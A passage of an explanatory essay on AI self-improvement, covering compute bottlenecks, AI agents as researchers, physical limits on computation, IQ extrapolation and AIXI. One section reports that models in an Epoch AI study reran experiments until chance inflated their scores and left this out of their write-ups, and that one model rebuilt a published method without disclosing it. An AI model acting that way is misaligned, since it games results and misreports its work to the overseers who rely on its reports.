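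The argument from steady gains depends on the scale used to measure them, as it does with chess ratings. But Thorstad is right that those who predict an explosion have to show that the returns are high enough to produce one, and estimates that cluster around the threshold don't show this.

#### Running out of chips for experiments

Computing power may be the most important bottleneck, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most would be waiting to run experiments. Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out of his model but calls it one of the biggest potential obstacles.

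As a rough calculation, suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling just one of them raises effort by a factor of 1.4. Suppose also that this computing power has doubled twice a year, like that of the largest training runs. Research effort would then have doubled about 1.62 times a year, the average of 1.24 for labour and 2 for computing power. Efficiency doubled 1.33 times a year, so each doubling of effort produced only 0.82 doublings of efficiency. With a fixed number of chips, AI could increase only labour, and each doubling of labour would produce 0.41 doublings of efficiency. To sustain itself, the feedback would have to be about two and a half times as strong, with each doubling of labour producing a full doubling of efficiency.

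In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates an even larger shortfall and thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong. He still expects very rapid progress, including superintelligence in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the results. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

There are good replies to the argument about experiments. Better researchers might learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, for example by finding mistakes before a run starts or by stopping a failing one early. Nobody knows how far this could go. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well labour can replace computing power in AI research range from not at all to quite easily. Companies also keep buying more chips, so AI progress could stay very fast even if it couldn't sustain itself without the new chips.

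### AI agents as researchers

AI agents already do well at research when they can use a score to check whether an idea works. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, gave an agent 11,000 hours on advanced chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture raised the model's average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's staff had used over 200,000 chip-hours of experiments to find their own best mixture.

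Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had similar success when Anthropic asked them to correct misbehaviour in other models. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports that the agents improved the results on all ten tests. Within six hours on average, their best method beat what experienced human researchers had proposed. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the approach works only to the extent that the tests measure what people want from a model.

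Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

#### Finding a new method without help

Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery of its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique.

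GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from existing work. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although they acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the result. Their final write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out.

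Two newer models had probably been trained on the human paper, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published technique, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt after several bad results. So part of the difficulty is carrying out ideas, even known ones.

This is good evidence that AI couldn't yet replace a successful research team, but it covers only one technique. The comparison is also hard, because Epoch AI chose a human project that had worked. Most human teams given the same chips would probably also fail to come up with an equally good idea.

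A study with a different design reached a similar conclusion. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and a $3,000 budget for running the AI. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

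The agents could read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments, but they had poor judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that they proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. When their own AI reviewers criticised a draft, they mostly added caveats instead of changing course. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores.

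Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at finding the next ones. The studies it covers don't yet show improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Whether AI companies are speeding up

AI agents can speed up AI progress without replacing researchers. OpenAI announced in September that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research department was logging 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, up from less than one in June. The agents rarely did high-level planning.

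These figures measure effort, and much more effort may produce only a modest speed-up. METR (2026) uses a formula that shows why. If researchers spend a share *p* of their time on coding and AI makes them *s* times as fast at it, their overall output rises by a factor of

*U* = (*p* *s*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *p*)^(1/(*σ*−1))

As before, *σ* measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. If extra code can't replace any other work, *σ* is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and output becomes 1.8 times as high. If *σ* is 2, researchers can replace much of their other work with code, for example by trying many variants instead of thinking hard about one, and output becomes 5.5 times as high.

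OpenAI reports that it surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But this is based on the researchers' own judgment, and they can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models released in the same year. However, this was a small pilot with one clearly scored task, the kind of work AI does best. It also didn't measure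 how much faster either group was than people without AI.

Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in overall progress by October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

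Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave quite a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements may not contradict each other. He may have meant any help that AI gives to the people who build its successor, which could bring out new models sooner without changing the long-term trend. The situation may also have changed since October. But the October report is based on measurements, so it is the stronger evidence until the company publishes newer ones.

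Companies also count human involvement differently. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. OpenAI's data, by contrast, show agents doing little high-level planning. Such figures don't clearly show which company is closer to automating its research. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI. Ord suggests that these reports include the generation time, especially for each main stage of training, because a steady fall would be one of the clearest signs that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

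## How much more computation physics allows

AI that improves itself would eventually reach one of Ord's ceilings, some of which physicists can calculate. Computing takes energy, and no signal travels faster than light. These facts limit computing, but the limits are far above what today's computers can do. How far they are above what the human brain can do is less certain, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

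### Brains and computers

The brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts. But signals in a computer's cables travel over a million times as fast as those in the fastest nerve fibres, which move at roughly 100 metres a second. These figures are firm because people can measure them.

Researchers can only guess at the brain's computing power. They usually express it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ of them a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many operations a second a computer would need to match a brain.

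One method is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a typical synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The other methods scale up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, or start from the brain's energy supply or its internal communication. Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. He adds that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the right software may be very hard to create even with the hardware.

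If 10¹⁵ is right, one H100 matches a brain in raw operations but uses 35 times as much power. At the ends of his range, the chip would equal a hundred brains or a hundredth of one. The brain's low power use gives people little economic protection, because the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

The argument that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person also includes a guess. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares count the steps for the nerve signal itself but not for the process that determines whether a cell fires. They would be surprised if that process took well over a thousand steps in a row, but nobody knows the number.

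People are much better than machines at learning from little material. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as many. Someone who read for eight hours a day over those 30 years would read about 1.3 billion words. Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of three trillion tokens, well over a thousand times as much text. Brains are physical systems that learn from far less than today's AI needs, which suggests that AI software still has a lot of room to improve.

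This comparison gives no reason to expect AI to stop at human level. The human brain has been limited by the size of the birth canal and, for most of history, by how much food parents could find, while a data centre can be as big as its owners can afford. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that being able to take in and pass on only a little information may help people, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world. A machine without that restriction might never develop such ideas. But language models already pick up many human ideas from human text, and engineers could restrict a machine's input if that helped.

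### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces a minimum amount of heat. Imagine a box that contains a single gas particle and has a divider in the middle. If the particle is on the left, the box stores a 0, and if it is on the right, a 1. To erase this bit, someone has to get the particle to the left without knowing where it started. They can remove the divider and slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. At a temperature *T*, the particle exerts a pressure of *kT*/*v* when the box has the volume *v*, where *k* is a constant of nature. Halving the volume from *V* to *V*/2 therefore takes the energy

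∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* = *kT* ln 2

All the energy used to erase a bit ends up as heat. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and under the second law of thermodynamics this must release a minimum amount of heat, whatever the device. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Landauer's limit also explains how Carlsmith could use the brain's energy supply to put an upper bound on its computation. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that.

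An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to ten, so the limit allows at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It puts current chips at about 10¹³, which means they could become three million times as efficient. That figure for current chips was high for March 2025. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, or 2.8 × 10¹² per joule. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which would bring the chips of late 2026 to about 10¹³.

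A useful chip needs more than the minimum energy per bit, because heat can flip a bit. If an energy barrier *E* protects the bit, the chance of a flip at each opportunity is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). At Landauer's minimum, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. With a barrier about 58 times as high, it falls to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows 10 to 100 times the minimum for reliability. This reduces the possible improvement in chips from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5.

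Chips of today's type will probably stop improving much earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated how many transistors must switch for each operation, how much energy each switch takes, and how much energy goes into charging the wires between transistors, which now uses more than the switching does. They concluded that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Four years of improvement at 40% a year would already have made them about four times as efficient. The remaining factor of 50 would take another 12 years at that pace, and any further progress would need a different kind of hardware.

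#### Ways around the limit, and other limits

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A circuit that adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum loses nothing, because subtraction recovers the other number. Computers built entirely from such reversible steps could in principle use less energy than the limit, but they would have to work slowly and store intermediate results until they could undo them. Nobody has built a large one. Cooling a chip lowers the limit, but in warm surroundings the refrigerator uses up all the energy saved.

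The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large computer can work together. Light travels only 16 cm during one tick of the H100's clock and takes a fifteenth of a second to go halfway round the Earth. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would experience that delay as 11 minutes. If it were spread across a Dyson swarm as wide as Mercury's orbit, a message from one side to the other would seem to take more than six weeks. Such a system would probably behave more like a civilisation than a single mind.

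The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit into a given space with a given amount of energy. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, the limit is about 10⁴² bits. The brain has only about 10¹⁵ synapses, so the bound is unlikely ever to constrain engineers.

### Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude

Forethought used such limits to estimate how far effective compute could grow if physics were the only constraint. It calls the result a rough research note. The table gives its estimates in orders of magnitude, both as published and after updating the inputs and allowing for reliable bits.

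| Source of growth | Forethought, March 2025 | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | about 10.5, possibly 5.5 to 15.5 |
| Better chips | 6 | about 5 |
| More energy on Earth | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| The rest of the Sun's energy | 9 | 9 to 10 |
| Total | 32 | about 30 |

Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use 100 times as much, and that solar power on Earth could increase humanity's energy supply 3,000-fold. Part of that 100-fold increase has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to 1% of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects data centres of all kinds to use about 3% by 2030.

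The 3,000-fold increase is physically possible but would require capturing about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing only 5%, the share Forethought assumed for its robot population, would reduce the gain on Earth to about four orders of magnitude. Energy collected in space could make up the difference, so the total would hardly change.

The last line requires a Dyson swarm. The Sun's whole output is about 10¹⁶ times 30 gigawatts, so Forethought's figure of 14 orders of magnitude for energy is fairly cautious and leaves most of the Sun's power for things other than AI.

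### How much better software could get

Software is the largest single item in the estimate and the least certain. Forethought reached its figure in two steps.

1. It assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. If the operations are equally useful, matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude.
2. It added four to ten more for ways in which software could be better than a brain. The total is 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

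The first step is out of date. *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, a model from that month would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ operations to train, a thirtieth of what Forethought assumed. That would shrink the gap to the brain from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.5. But Carlsmith's range for the brain matters more, because it puts the gap anywhere from 1.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude.

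There are good reasons for the second step but little data. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, and much of what they study is poorly taught. The brain evolved by blind trial and error, and people have to coordinate through language. This suggests that better learners than us are possible, but the estimate of how much better comes from interviews in which Tom Davidson asked people to guess. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he agreed that the true uncertainty is far larger than in his model.

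Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a gain of about threefold a year for running openly available models. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 12 years at the tenfold rate and 25 years at the threefold rate. These rates don't show whether the improvement can continue for that long.

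Much of the past gain in training efficiency also depended on larger computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses an estimate that training became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but only 155 times as efficient with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Much of the difference comes from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design was about sixfold in small experiments and 28-fold in experiments with a hundred times the compute. So with a fixed number of chips, eight years brought a gain of only about two orders of magnitude, and a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would be a very long way off.

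Forethought points out that this could also be a reason for optimism, because much larger computers might make it worthwhile to use methods that nobody has any use for today. But that possibility also makes past progress an even poorer guide to where progress ends.

Another part of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, a small language model, learned from a larger model's output and kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. This method reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but someone has to train the larger model first, so it does little to raise the ceiling. A gain of several orders of magnitude is plausible because the brain learns so efficiently, but there is hardly any evidence for the last six or seven of Forethought's twelve.

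### What the extra computation would buy

The simplest use for more computing power is to run more minds. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for a human-level mind, and chips reached Landauer's limit, each mind would need about 30 millionths of a watt. The kilowatt used by an electric heater could run 30 million of them, and the Sun's total output could run about 10³¹.

Developers could also make each mind faster or cleverer. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a millionfold increase in effective compute could bring a thousand times as many copies of the AI, each thinking four times as fast. That accounts for a factor of 4,000, and the remaining factor of 250 would go into ability. If the AIs started at the level of top human experts, they would end up ahead of those experts by about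 three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. This is a guess, but it illustrates how a huge increase in compute can turn into a moderate increase in each system's ability.

Similarly, the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 implies that 12 more orders of magnitude of computation would cut the remaining loss to a quarter, and 32 would cut it to a fortieth.

### Whether an AI could have an IQ of 1000

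A 2026 estimate on the forum LessWrong converts compute into IQ points, using the fact that success on a test tends to follow an S-shaped curve.

1. On a typical AI test, models go from 10% to 90% correct while their effective training compute grows about tenfold.
2. On a typical IQ question, people go from 10% to 90% correct as their IQ rises by about 50 points.
3. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 50 points.

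If *C* is an AI's effective training compute and *C*₁₀₀ the amount at which it would match an average person, then

IQ = 100 + 50 log₁₀(*C*/*C*₁₀₀)

An IQ of 1000 therefore takes 18 orders of magnitude more computation than an IQ of 100. The author expects about five of these orders of magnitude to come from better chips and would be surprised if algorithms added much more than five. More electricity could add about two before AI needed a far larger economy. The table compares these estimates with Forethought's original figures and, for simplicity, treats today's AI as having an IQ of 100.

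| What the calculation includes | Orders of magnitude | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| The author's figures | 12 | 700 |
| The same, with Forethought's 12 for software | 19 | 1050 |
| Forethought, with energy from Earth | 23 | 1250 |
| Forethought, with the whole Sun | 32 | 1700 |

Replacing only the software figure makes an IQ of 1000 achievable, so the disagreement about AI on Earth is mainly about software. With a Dyson swarm, the author's own figures would also allow an IQ of 1000. The author thinks an IQ of around 2000 would be physically impossible anywhere in the solar system.

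These estimates depend on how many IQ points AI gains from each tenfold increase in compute. The author considers anything from 25 to 100 points reasonable, which means reaching an IQ of 1000 could take between 9 and 36 orders of magnitude more compute. On IQ questions kept off the internet, AI gained only 15 to 20 points a year while effective compute grew about tenfold annually. The author treats this as a lower bound because AI's uneven abilities hold back its total score. Training data would also have to grow, by about nine orders of magnitude if compute grew by 18, and outside fields like mathematics and programming, much of that data would have to come from new research.

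#### Why the scale may not stretch that far

Ordinary IQ scores rank people against each other, with the average set at 100 and about two-thirds of people scoring between 85 and 115. On this scale, only one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, so there is nobody to compare with an IQ of 300 or 1000. The LessWrong estimate avoids this problem by using the difficulty of questions instead of ranks, but its human data cover only IQs from about 70 to 145.

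Compute also can't explain why some people are more intelligent than others. Someone with an IQ of 150 doesn't have ten times as much brain as someone with an IQ of 100. The similar shapes of two S-curves are weak evidence that they measure the same quantity, especially because people design AI tests to be neither too easy nor too hard, which affects how quickly models master them.

A single number for intelligence makes sense for people because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. AI's abilities are less closely linked, and some models can prove famous theorems but fail at office work. The author expects future systems to be uneven too, and imagines an AI with an IQ of 300 to 500 in mathematics that is less impressive in geology or urban planning.

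The logarithm also makes large IQ numbers easy to misread. An IQ of 1000 wouldn't mean ten times the intelligence of an average person. One view is that the difference between two scores matters rather than their ratio, and that a mind 100 points ahead would reliably win any contest that depended on solving hard problems. On that view, even an AI with an IQ of 250 would be far ahead of nearly everyone.

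*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a safer approach by putting AI models and the difficulty of many tests on one scale without assuming anything about how ability grows with compute. The resulting scores can look like IQs (GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index), but they measure models relative to one another, not relative to people.

### AIXI, the best possible agent in theory

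Mathematicians have also described an upper bound on intelligence itself. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, devised AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. It starts with no knowledge of its world, and each action it takes earns a reward, which may be zero. In simplified form, it works as follows.

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes.
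2. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2^(−*n*), so simple explanations count for more. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.
3. After each observation, it drops the programs that predicted something else.
4. It chooses the action that leads to the highest total reward on average across the remaining programs, looking ahead as far as its goal requires.

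Suppose AIXI is given the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16. Countless programs print them, but "keep doubling" is among the shortest, so AIXI predicts 32. If the next number is 31, it drops that program and relies on the simplest ones that still fit.

Hutter and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence adds up how well an agent does in every world that a computer could simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−*K*) *V*

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes a world, and *V* is the reward the agent can expect there. No agent can score higher than AIXI. On average, AIXI learns as much from each observation as any agent could. It still has to explore and makes mistakes at first, so even unlimited thinking can't fully replace experiments.

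We can learn little from AIXI about what anyone could build, mainly because no computer can run it. Running it would require a way to tell which programs eventually produce an answer, and Turing proved that no program can always do this. Simple approximations are possible but hopelessly slow. If a computer tries every program up to a certain length, each extra bit doubles the work, so Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude more computation would allow programs only 106 bits longer, about 13 characters of text.

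Genewein and colleagues discuss further problems with AIXI. It is best on average over all possible worlds, but people care about the actual world, where a more specialised system may do better on a given set of tasks. Which programs count as short depends on the programming language. The original theory also places AIXI outside the world it reasons about, so AIXI can't consider that someone might damage or copy it, though a 2025 extension addresses this.

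Genewein and colleagues still see a connection between AIXI and current AI. A language model trained to predict vast amounts of varied text is a crude but practical version of AIXI's predictor, and adding planning to it would follow AIXI's design. They take this as some support for the idea that today's methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.
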